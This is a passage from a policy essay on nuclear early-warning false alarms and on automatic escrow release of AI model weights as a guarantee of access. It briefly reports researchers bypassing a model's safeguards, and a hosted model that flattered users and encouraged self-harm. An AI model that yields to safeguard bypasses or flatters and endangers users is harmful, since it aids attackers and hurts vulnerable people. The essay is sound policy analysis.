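| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
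| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls the other command centres into a conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:57 | The conference ends |

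The officers could see data directly from satellites and radars, which showed nothing unusual. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the duty officers had therefore known from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. Yet they took half an hour to end it, and they upgraded the conference nine minutes after NORAD rejected the data. Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for this. He suspects that people were following checklists that had no entry for "I don't trust this thing".

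NORAD then added a program to recognize the error if it came back. When it did, on 6 June, the program failed to identify it immediately. The Strategic Air Command again ordered crews to start their engines, although everyone knew by then that the equipment was producing false warnings. NORAD rejected the alarm within about four minutes, but the Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 17 minutes.

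Brown concluded that "human safeguards" had worked, and assured Carter that nobody would take an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer data. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studied the incidents, was less confident and argued that officers might have gone further if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible. According to GAO, less than three months before the June alarms the Soviet Union had launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one at first seemed to be heading for the United States.

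Journalists asked what would happen if Soviet officers saw American forces going on alert and responded with an alert of their own. An unnamed defence official could only reply, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". Two automatic systems might provoke each other this way even if each correctly detected the other's actions.

### Petrov and the five missiles

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, which it classified as a missile attack. The centre's equipment automatically passed the alarm to higher command. Petrov's crew found no fault in the hardware or software, but they could not see any launches in the satellite images. Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

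He said he doubted the warning because a surprise attack seemed unlikely, even though relations with the United States were bad, and because he expected a real attack to involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier and whose software he worked on himself. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) notes that the system had gone into service before it was fully ready. Ground radar showed nothing unusual. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal from a satellite in difficult lighting.

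### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway toward the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. It rose to about 1,500 kilometres, in view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula, and by all indications the system raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much bigger than any previously launched from the Norwegian site.

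The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with the military leadership. Podvig doubts this account. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that officers demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. The news agency Interfax had reported that Russia shot the rocket down, although Russia had no missile defences in the area, and withdrew the report about an hour later.

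### How dangerous were 1983 and 1995?

Podvig argues that people have exaggerated the danger in both cases. The 1983 alarm would have passed through three more levels of command, and he thinks somebody would have recognized it as false even without Petrov. It had apparently reached the General Staff automatically, and false alarms arrived there fairly regularly. There is no evidence that officers there were about to treat this one as real. If they had, they could at most have sent the preliminary command, and the leaders would still have waited for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch. The same limit applied in 1995, and there is no account of anyone sending the command then.

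This is a good answer to the claim that one man's judgment prevented a nuclear war. But it depends on the rule that no launch order could go out before an explosion, and General Korobushin maintained that the missile forces were preparing to fire before the first impact. Petrov had to make his report without knowing what it would lead to.

The argument may also apply less well to Russia today than it did to the Soviet Union. In 2024 Russia amended its nuclear doctrine to allow nuclear use if it has reliable data about a massive launch of air and space weapons, without specifying that the weapons must be nuclear. Podvig says an actual move to launch on warning would definitely make false alarms more dangerous.

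### Facts that no sensor supplied

In these incidents, people used knowledge that did not come from radars or satellites. The designers of an automatic system could write some of that knowledge into a rule.

| What people knew | Where it mattered | Could a rule contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| A real attack would involve many missiles | Petrov, 1983 | Yes, as a minimum number, but the 2,020 missiles of June 1980 would have passed the test |
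| The equipment was new or known to be faulty | Petrov, 1983; the 6 June alarm | Partly, by giving it less weight, which would also make the system slower to detect a real attack |
| No political crisis was leading to war | Petrov, 1983 | Hardly, because someone would have to define a crisis in advance |
| Other instruments showed nothing | American alarms, 1979 and 1980 | Yes, if the instruments do not share a fault |
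| Someone had announced the launch | Norway, 1995 | Yes, if the announcement reaches the system, though it apparently did not reach the operators |

Podvig considers it especially important that Soviet officers expected nuclear war to come after a long crisis or a conventional war, so they could dismiss an alarm that came without either. They also knew that their warning systems often failed. In some ways this made the systems safer than ones that almost never failed, because nobody trusted them enough to act on their alarms alone.

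Political knowledge can also mislead people. In February 1983 the KGB, which was searching for signs of a surprise attack, told its foreign stations that the West would probably prepare one in the greatest secrecy, perhaps disguised as an exercise (National Security Archive, 2018). An officer who believed this might have taken the calm on 26 September as a sign of deception. Petrov reasonably expected an attack to be huge and to follow a crisis, but some people in Moscow thought differently.

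### When automation pays

An automatic system may make an attack less likely, but it adds the risk of a false trigger. Let *a* be the yearly chance of an attack without the system, *b* the yearly chance with it, and *f* the yearly chance of a false trigger. If every failure costs the same, and the tiny chance of two failures in one year is ignored, the system is worth having only if

*a* − *b* > *f*.

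An automatic system prevents more disasters than it causes only if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than its yearly chance of a false trigger. If it cuts the chance of attack from 0.5 to 0.2 percent a year and has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a false trigger, it prevents, on average, three times as many disasters as it causes.

An automatic system can lower the chance of attack by at most *a*, because that chance cannot fall below zero. If the chance was 0.05 percent to begin with, a system with a 0.1 percent chance of a false trigger does more harm than good even if it deters every attacker. A country whose ordinary forces already deter attack well therefore has the least to gain from automation.

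These systems run for decades, so even a small yearly risk of a false trigger accumulates. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of forty years without a false trigger is 0.999 to the fortieth power, or about 96.1 percent. The chance of at least one is therefore about 3.9 percent, or roughly one in 25.

Assuming equal losses favors the automatic system when the defender would otherwise yield. In the nuclear game, the defender loses 20 by yielding to an attack and 100 by retaliating, whether an attack or a fault sets off the retaliation. The system then reduces the expected loss only if *b* + *f* is less than one-fifth of *a*. If the chance of attack is 1 percent a year, the system has to bring the combined risk below 0.2 percent. The losses from a mistaken release of an AI system would be different again. In the nuclear case, the owner's calculation also leaves out the people in other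 countries whom a false trigger would kill.

The benefit outweighs the risk by more if leaders switch the system on only in a crisis. Two weeks of a 0.1 percent yearly risk comes to about 0.004 percent. If the crisis carries a 1 percent chance of attack and the system halves it, the benefit is more than a hundred times the added risk. False alarms would probably become more common in a crisis because of troop movements and exercises, but they would have to become over a hundred times more common to cancel the gain. This is probably the strongest argument for the kind of arrangement Korobushin described, but it depends on leaders switching the system off again, which Soviet officials who regarded the whole early 1980s as a pre-war period might not have done.

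Nobody can measure *f* well enough to settle the matter. A system with a 2 percent yearly chance of a false trigger, twenty times the figure used above, would still have about a 45 percent chance of running for forty years without one, so owners who relied on its record could badly underestimate the risk.

### The sensor trade-off

Designers can make false triggers rarer by requiring several sensors to agree. Suppose a system has three independent sensors, perhaps for light, ground shock and radiation, and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year. The chance that all three give a false alarm in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The chance of a false trigger is even lower, because the three alarms would also have to happen at about the same time.

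The three sensors may share a power supply, a computer or a piece of software, and a fault in any of these could make all three fail together. If the chance of such a fault is one in a thousand a year, it is a thousand times more likely than three separate errors. Connecting more sensors to the same computer would not reduce that chance.

| Sensors that must agree | False trigger, sensors independent | False trigger, with a shared fault | Real attacks missed |
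|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3.0% a year | 3.1% a year | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% a year | 0.13% a year | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% a year | 0.10% a year | 14% |

Requiring all three sensors to detect an attack makes the system more likely to miss a real one. If each sensor has a 95 percent chance of detecting an attack, the chance that all three do is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, so the system misses about 14 percent of attacks. When the sensors share a fault, requiring only two gives almost the same protection against false triggers and misses far fewer attacks.

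In each of the American false alarms, a single fault affected several command posts at once. In 1979 test data appeared on NORAD's screen as well as the others, so its officers had to check the satellites and radars directly. In 1980 one component at NORAD put false numbers on the displays of three other command posts. NORAD's own screen was unaffected because its data came by another route, so NORAD could correct the others. NORAD then added a display showing what it was sending to the other posts and changed its line checks so that they no longer looked like warnings. GAO expected these and other remedies to prevent the same faults, but cautioned that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

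The Soviet requirement that nuclear explosions be detected was a much better safeguard than a second radar would have been. No nuclear weapon exploded in any of these incidents, so a system that reliably detected explosions would have ignored them all. But it would need to take its evidence directly from the ground and the air. At one point on 3 June 1980, the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles that had "already impacted", and a computer that relied on the warning messages could have counted those as hits.

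A designer concerned only with deterrence can reasonably accept quite a few missed attacks in exchange for fewer false triggers. In the earlier Perimeter example, the chance of retaliation was 28 percent. A 14 percent chance of missing an attack would lower it to 24 percent, still well above the roughly 9 percent needed to deter an attacker in the nuclear game.

### The case against relying on people

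Supporters of automation can point out that people fail too. With missiles minutes away, an officer may freeze, refuse to help kill millions of people, or panic and fire when he should wait. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile off Oregon. William Odom, a trained officer and Brzezinski's military assistant, called the experience "chilling" and said it made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). During another false alarm, Brzezinski was ready to retaliate before anyone had confirmed the attack.

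Repeated false alarms may also make people ignore a real one, which Brown told Carter in 1980 he was determined to prevent. The distrust that helped Petrov would have been a serious weakness if the missiles had been real, whereas repeated false alarms do not make a machine less likely to respond. People can also cause the disaster. In January 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov warned a West German politician that the person at the nuclear button "could be a drunken American sergeant or a drug addict."

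Officers who would refuse to launch half the time halve the chance of retaliation, which may still be enough to deter an attack. But an officer who panics can start a war by mistake, and replacing him with a machine makes sense if the machine is less likely to start one that way.

To match a false-trigger rate of 0.1 percent a year, officers facing five serious alarms a year could wrongly accept no more than about one in 5,000. GAO counted five threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980, though Podvig thinks the last entry is an error. The officers rejected the alarm each time, but these are far too few cases to show that people are that reliable.

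A government can also require both the sensors and an officer to agree. Suppose the sensors produce a false trigger in 0.1 percent of years and the officer would wrongly approve one in ten of them. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch falls to 0.01 percent, or about 0.4 percent over forty years. If he would also refuse to launch in half of real attacks, and the sensors miss 14 percent of attacks, retaliation still follows 43 percent of the time. These figures assume that the officer's errors are independent of the machine's, which won't be true if he sees only the machine's display and has a checklist that requires him to trust it.

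## Why automatic release makes a promise of AI access believable

An access guarantee is a promise by a state or company to keep another country supplied with an AI system. In return, the country would usually accept limits on its own AI development. The supplier could back the promise with an automatic commitment, under which the country would receive the system itself if the supplier stopped providing access.

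Most people use advanced AI systems over the internet. The model runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can cut off a user at any time. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can run the model without the supplier, given enough computing power.

### A promise that gets harder to keep

Suppose a state closes its own AI programme in exchange for access to a foreign model. Before the deal, the supplier wants the state to join, so it has good reason to promise generous terms. A few years later, the state's researchers have left and its computers are out of date. The supplier already has what it bargained for, while serving the state still takes up computing power. It could gain more by raising the price, or by threatening to cut off access unless the state makes concessions on trade or foreign policy. A state that foresees this may refuse to join.

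Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan today but will no longer be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected happens in between. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using patents as one example. A government promises patents to encourage invention, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it. Inventors who expect the government to allow copying will invent less. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a government can do better by following a fixed rule than by choosing the best policy afresh each time.

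The defender in the nuclear game has the same problem. But a supplier can also have an honest reason to refuse access. If it discovers that its model helps criminals break into hospitals, stopping the service is a response to new information, not time inconsistency. The recipient loses access either way and may be unable to tell the real reason.

### How the United States withdrew access in June 2026

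American rules on access have changed repeatedly. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a framework that placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time and sorted countries into three tiers, with eighteen close allies at the top (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

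On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on computer security. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

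The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic maintains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government's broader reason, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), was Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's written concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. A person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

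The cut-off affected allies as much as rivals. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that many close allies were already relying on Mythos. Companies that used the models through the large cloud platforms lost them at the same time, because the order bound Anthropic and the platforms could not prevent it.

The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). But Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again "should circumstances change" (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). In the same period, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's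 request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners.

This episode is strong evidence that a government is able and willing to cut off a leading model within hours. It is weaker evidence of time inconsistency, because the government said it was responding to a newly discovered danger, and it had not promised anyone lasting access. The government also overruled the supplier, which wanted to keep its customers, so a guarantee signed by a company alone would have given little protection.

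Foreign governments reacted much as the theory predicts. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. CEPA reports that European and Asian customers began looking for less erratic suppliers, including Chinese developers whose weights anyone can download. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could also stop releasing those weights.

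### What current proposals offer as assurance

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes attempts at the June 2026 G7 summit to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced AI. A government that can add a country to such a scheme can normally remove that country later.

Researchers have mostly discussed access to AI as one form of "benefit sharing". Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits. Several plans for international control of AI use such benefits to persuade states to join. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes distributing the gains from a joint laboratory among its members. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats shared technology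 as an incentive for states that are not at the forefront of AI.

Assurances of AI access are often weak. Under a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), members would only "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question what recourse other states would have if a party with sole control of AI development broke an agreement.

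Woodward and Rogoyski go further and want dependent states to negotiate published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies, using security-of-supply agreements in energy and defence as a template. These terms would make a cut-off slower and more embarrassing, but a determined supplier could still go ahead, and the recipient would have to seek a remedy while it had no access to the model.

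The strongest assurance comes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. One of its options is to transfer a model's weights to a licensed organisation in each participating country. Nobody could then cut the country off from that model, though the partnership could refuse to send the next one. The supplier would also give up control at the start, before anyone had broken a promise.

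None of these proposals appears to include automatic release, which would unlock the weights only if the supplier cut off access. The argument for it comes from deterrence theory.

### How automatic release would work

Automatic release would use escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds something valuable and hands it over when a stated condition occurs. Software companies already deposit source code this way, so that customers can maintain a program if its maker goes out of business. For an AI model, it might work as follows:

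1. The supplier encrypts a copy of the weights and deposits it in a data centre outside its own country.
2. It divides the decryption key among, say, five custodians in different countries, so that any three of them can reconstruct it and fewer cannot.
3. The agreement states the condition for release, for example that the recipient has had no access for 30 days in a row.
4. Monitors independent of both sides record whether the service is working.
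5. If the condition occurs, the custodians combine their parts of the key and give the result to the recipient. The supplier has no vote, and the custodians' instructions leave them nothing to decide.
6. The recipient decrypts the weights and runs the model on its own computers.

A computer could replace the custodians and release the key when the monitors' signal stopped, but it would also release the key if the monitors' equipment failed.

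The order of June 2026, which required a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, could have blocked the release if the weights or most of the custodians had been in the United States. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that the weights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models normally never leave the United States, and that foreigners buy only the use of them. The government could also forbid a deposit abroad, so it would have to agree to one before any dispute.

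Whether a suspension triggers a release also depends on the length of the waiting period. The suspension of Fable 5 would have triggered one under a 14-day wait but not under a 30-day wait. A supplier could also reduce the quality of the service without stopping it. When Fable 5 came back, its new safeguard blocked more harmless requests during routine programming, and the service passed blocked requests to an older model. A condition that counted only days without service would not cover this, while one that measured quality would give the two sides more to dispute.

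The recipient needs proof that the deposit is genuine. Inspectors could decrypt a copy in a sealed facility and check that it answers test questions the way the live service does. They would have to repeat the check for every new model, because a supplier could leave an obsolete one in escrow. The recipient also needs enough hardware to run the model. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI recommends running its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, Kimi K3, on at least 64 specialised processors working together.

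### When a state should join

Suppose access is worth 100 to a state, its own independent programme is worth 60, and it must abandon the programme to join. If it sees a 50 percent chance that the supplier will deliver, joining is worth 50 on average, so it stays out. At 90 percent, joining is worth 90 on average, so it joins. The threshold is 60 percent, far above the 9 percent that deters the attacker in the nuclear game, because the programme the state gives up is worth 60 percent as much as access.

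Release adds a second way for the state to get the model. If the supplier delivers half the time, and release works in 80 percent of the remaining cases, the state gets the model 90 percent of the time. A released copy would be worth less than the live service because it would receive no updates. If the copy is worth 70, the value of joining is as follows.

| Chance that the supplier delivers | Joining without release | Joining with release |
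|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 64.8 |
| 50% | 50 | 78 |
| 90% | 90 | 95.6 |

With release, the state should join in every row, even if it thinks the supplier will probably cheat. A poor backup can be enough to justify joining. If the chance of delivery is 50 percent, a release that works 80 percent of the time makes joining the better choice as long as the copy is worth more than 25.

Automatic release also affects the supplier. Suppose the supplier gains 10 by continuing the service and 25 by cutting off a state that has no alternative, because it can then extract concessions. Without release, it cuts the state off. If a cut-off hands over the weights, the supplier's payoff is −15, because it loses its customer, its leverage and its control over the model. If release works 80 percent of the time, the expected payoff from a cut-off is 0.2 × 25 − 0.8 × 15, or −7. That is less than 10, so the supplier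 continues the service, as it would whenever it thought the chance of release was above 37.5 percent. The recipient can work this out too, so it considers the supplier more likely to deliver.

A large cash deposit that the supplier would lose by breaking its promise could give it the same incentive to keep it. But if the supplier broke the promise anyway, the recipient would have money and no model, which is poor compensation for a state that needs the model to protect its power grid.

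The calculation assumes that the supplier wants leverage. In June 2026 the government's stated aim was to keep the models away from foreign military intelligence services, and releasing the weights abroad would have defeated that aim. A government in that position might keep the service running because it knew a cut-off would trigger the release. It might also try to seize the deposit or pressure the custodians, so release could be least likely to work when the recipient needs it.

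The example also applies to few states. Woodward and Rogoyski find that only the United States and China are on a credible path to building leading models independently. If a state's own programme is worth only 10, it should join as soon as it sees more than a 10 percent chance of delivery, so the supplier need not offer it a better guarantee. Guarantees matter most in persuading states that could build something of their own. Satellite navigation is an encouraging precedent for those states, though not for suppliers, because Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. The United States had deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis afterwards.

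### The uranium bank

The closest existing arrangement supplies nuclear fuel. Many countries run power reactors on low-enriched uranium bought from abroad. A country that fears losing its supply might build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. To reduce that fear, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a fuel bank in Kazakhstan of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill the core of one large reactor. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and the uranium arrived in late 2019.

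A member state can buy from the bank if it meets set criteria. It must have lost its supply and be unable to restore it on the commercial market or through a deal with another government. It must have an agreement that places all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA inspection. The agency must also have concluded that the state has not diverted nuclear material, and its board must not be considering any problem with the state's inspections. The state pays in advance. It does not have to give up the right to enrich uranium, so the bank's conditions are lighter than those of the AI bargain described here.

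The IAEA owns the uranium in its fuel bank and keeps it outside the territory of the country that might cut off supplies. An AI escrow would need to copy this arrangement. But release from the bank is not automatic, because the IAEA's Director General decides whether a state meets the criteria, and some criteria are open to dispute. Officials might disagree about whether a state could still find fuel on the market at a very high price. Countries on the board, including large suppliers, might make a state ineligible by raising a question about its inspections. No state is known to have drawn on the bank, so nobody has seen how its officials would behave under pressure from a powerful supplier.

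Officials with set criteria could still make an AI guarantee persuasive. Suppose the equipment works 80 percent of the time and the officials approve three-quarters of valid requests. For the state that expects delivery half the time and values a released copy at 70, joining is then worth 71, compared with 60 for staying out. If the supplier's influence reduces approvals to one in five, joining is worth 55.6 and the state stays out. It joins only if the officials approve more than about 36 percent of valid requests.

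A bank of uranium is also easier to stock than a bank of models. One supplier's enriched uranium is a close substitute for another's, and it does not become obsolete in a year. But a reactor uses up its fuel, and the state then depends on suppliers again, whereas it can copy released weights as often as it likes.

### Where the comparison with nuclear threats holds and where it breaks

When the time comes, the supplier would rather not give the access it promised, and the defender would rather not retaliate. A secret escrow would persuade nobody, just as a secret Perimeter could deter nobody. The prospect of release also discourages the supplier from breaking its promise, as the prospect of retaliation discourages an attacker from striking. If either threat works completely, nobody has to carry it out.

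Unlike a nuclear threat, which is never carried out if it succeeds, an access guarantee has to be honoured by the supplier every day. The automatic release that backs the guarantee is also more likely to be needed than nuclear retaliation. No country has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945, while users of Fable 5 lost access three days after its launch. Custodians should expect to use the release key, so it is more important that the deposit is up to date and that the recipient has practised running the model.

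Release gives the recipient back most of what it has lost, whereas retaliation punishes an attacker. This removes much of the puzzle that troubled Gregory Kavka, because a custodian who hands over a key is keeping an agreement, not killing millions of people for no purpose. A recipient can therefore expect human custodians to act more readily than an attacker can expect officers in a bunker to launch. The case for replacing people with a machine is weaker here than it was for Perimeter, although custodians may still give in to a powerful supplier, or hesitate if they believe a release would be dangerous and irreversible.

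Unlike an attacker, who never wants the defender to retaliate, a recipient may want the release to happen. If a released copy is worth 70 and the live service 100, the recipient prefers the service. But a government that wanted to use the model in ways the supplier forbids might prefer the copy, because anyone who holds the weights can train the safeguards out. If it valued the copy at 110, it would gain by provoking a cut-off or faking one. It might openly break the limits it had accepted, or disconnect its own users and blame the supplier. The agreement would have to rule out release after interruptions that the recipient caused, and somebody would have to decide who caused each one.

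## What automatic release cannot take back, and designs that keep some judgment

If custodians hand over the key to a model's weights by mistake, nobody can undo it, whereas a supplier that stops a hosted service by mistake can restart it the next day. Under automatic release, the people who draft an agreement must therefore identify, perhaps years in advance, every case in which a permanent transfer would be right.

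### Why a release is final

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as the distinctive risk of models with public weights. Once the weights are out, anyone can copy, change and share them, and the developer cannot recall them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) compares a hosted model with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. Outside evaluators found that the hosted model flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm, but a developer can patch such a fault or withdraw the model. OpenAI had no such remedy for gpt-oss-120b, which now has more than three million downloads a month.

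According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer of an open-weight model can no longer see what people do with it after release or trace misuse to its source, and a single copy without the safety features can spread to many users.

These works are about models that anyone can download, whereas an escrow would give the weights to one government. That government could guard them, but the supplier couldn't check that it had, and a single theft could make the model public. The *Framework* adds that the largest models take money and expertise to run and modify, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. A state that could have built its own advanced AI would be one of these actors.

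The harm a release does depends on what is already available. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "marginal risk" for the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and technologies already pose. This risk may be small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. But a state that gives up its own programme will want a model well ahead of the freely available ones, and releasing such a model adds the most risk.

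### What the drafters may not foresee

Suppose a coup replaces the recipient's government and the new rulers threaten their neighbours. The supplier no longer trusts the recipient and cuts off the service. Thirty days later the custodians, following their instructions, give the new rulers the weights. The same thing happens if the old government stays in power but secretly restarts the AI programme it had promised to close, and the supplier cuts off the service in response. Because release depends only on the number of days without service, the custodians hand over the weights whether the supplier had good reason to stop or betrayed the recipient.

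The model may also prove more dangerous than anyone thought when they signed. OpenAI rates its models on its own scale, where "Critical" is the top level and "High" is the next one down. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High in cyber capability as a precaution, according to the system card. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. These are different models, so this does not show that a stored model grew more dangerous. But if an agreement signed in February covered whatever model was the supplier's best, by September it would have covered one rated a level higher.

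A service can stop for reasons unrelated to either government. A fire might close a data centre for 31 days, or the supplier might go bankrupt. Suppliers also routinely replace old models with better ones, and if the agreement names the old model, retiring it meets the condition for release.

The deposited model also goes out of date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 only twelve weeks after Claude Fable 5. On 7 September 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which compares AI models. By 29 September, Claude Opus 5.5, then a week old, was ahead of both. Custodians who replaced the deposit once a year would usually be holding a model that several others had overtaken.

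Finally, both sides may later want to change what they signed. They might agree to suspend the service for 45 days while engineers repair a security flaw. If the custodians have no authority to accept this, the key is released on day 30 even though neither side wants it to be.

### How much risk the supplier can accept

In the joining example, a state gave up a programme worth 60 for access worth 100. Suppose the supplier gains 40 from the state's accession and would lose 200 from a harmful release. If *h* is the chance of a harmful release over the life of the agreement, a fully automatic guarantee is worth 40 − 200*h* to the supplier, which is positive only while *h* is below 20 percent. A risk of 2.2 percent a year adds up to about 20 percent over ten years.

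Now suppose reviewers check each release before it happens. They will sometimes block a release that should have gone ahead, which makes the guarantee worth less to the state. Take a state that expects the supplier to cut it off for certain, so that only the release matters. If the release works 90 percent of the time and the copy is as good as the live service, joining is worth 90. When the reviewers wrongly block one proper release in three, joining is worth 60, the same as staying out. They can therefore wrongly block up to a third. (With the milder figures used earlier, where the supplier delivered half the time and the copy was worth 70, they could block almost two-thirds.)

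If the same reviewers stop three-quarters of harmful releases, the supplier's expected loss falls from 200*h* to 50*h*, and the guarantee is worth having as long as *h* is below 80 percent.

| Chance of a harmful release without review | Supplier's payoff, automatic release | Supplier's payoff, release after review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 35 |
| 20% | 0 | 30 |
| 50% | −60 | 15 |
| 80% | −120 | 0 |

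The figures in the last column hold only if the state joins. If the state expects the reviewers to block 40 percent of proper releases, joining is worth 54 to it, so it stays out and the supplier gets nothing. A supplier facing only a 10 percent risk might sensibly keep the automatic version, which is worth 20, if it doubted it could find reviewers the state would trust.

The assumption that reviewers stop three-quarters of harmful releases is probably too optimistic for dangers nobody has discovered yet, though reviewers would be unlikely to miss a coup. The 200 also excludes losses to other countries, and including them would lower both limits.

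### Rules with a costly exit

Economists have studied the same trade-off in central banking. In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Average inflation falls, but the banker does too little when a severe shock hits the economy. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, although using it would also harm the government. It would accept that harm in an extreme shock, but not over an ordinary disagreement. The banker knows this and gives way when the shock is extreme. This arrangement does better than either a banker whom nobody can remove or a government that sets policy as it likes.

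A supplier could face the same kind of cost. In the earlier example it gained 10 by continuing the service and 25 by cutting the state off without a release, so cutting the state off gained it 15 more. Suppose it may cancel any release by paying 50. It would then lose money by cancelling merely to gain leverage, but it would still pay 50 to avoid a loss of 200. Nobody has to judge the supplier's motives, because cancelling is worth the payment only in the second case.

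The payment won't deter a supplier that values the leverage more than the money. A rich government in a serious quarrel might willingly pay even a large sum. And if the money goes to the recipient, the recipient gains by frightening the supplier into paying.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied people who know they will be tempted to spend but also expect to learn things that should change their plans. The best rule for them always includes a minimum level of savings, which removes the worst choices and leaves the rest open. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the paper's results and showed that the best contract can also include "money-burning", a penalty that benefits nobody. For AI access, this suggests paying the cancellation price to a third party or destroying the money, so that the recipient has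 no reason to provoke a cancellation.

Halac and Yared apply the approach to rules on government budgets, where no constitution can prescribe a policy for every shock. In their model, only the government observes the shock, much as a supplier may be the only one to know what its own model can do. A rule that relies on the supplier to report honestly would fail, but one that makes the report expensive might work.

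### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The UN has tried a rule that was partly automatic and partly left to governments. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. Its partners worried about what would happen if it cheated. Normally the Security Council can impose sanctions only if nine of its fifteen members vote for them and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) vetoes them. Iran might have broken the deal and counted on a friendly permanent member to veto new sanctions.

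The answer in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) was to reverse the default:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. Within 30 days the Council votes on a draft that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted one after ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.

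A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could therefore veto a draft that would keep them lifted. Just Security calls this "a veto-proof path" to restoring them. The drafters also set limits on the process. The state that gave notice could stop it by reporting that the problem was solved. Restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts signed earlier. The arrangement would expire after ten years, on 18 October 2025, unless a state used it first.

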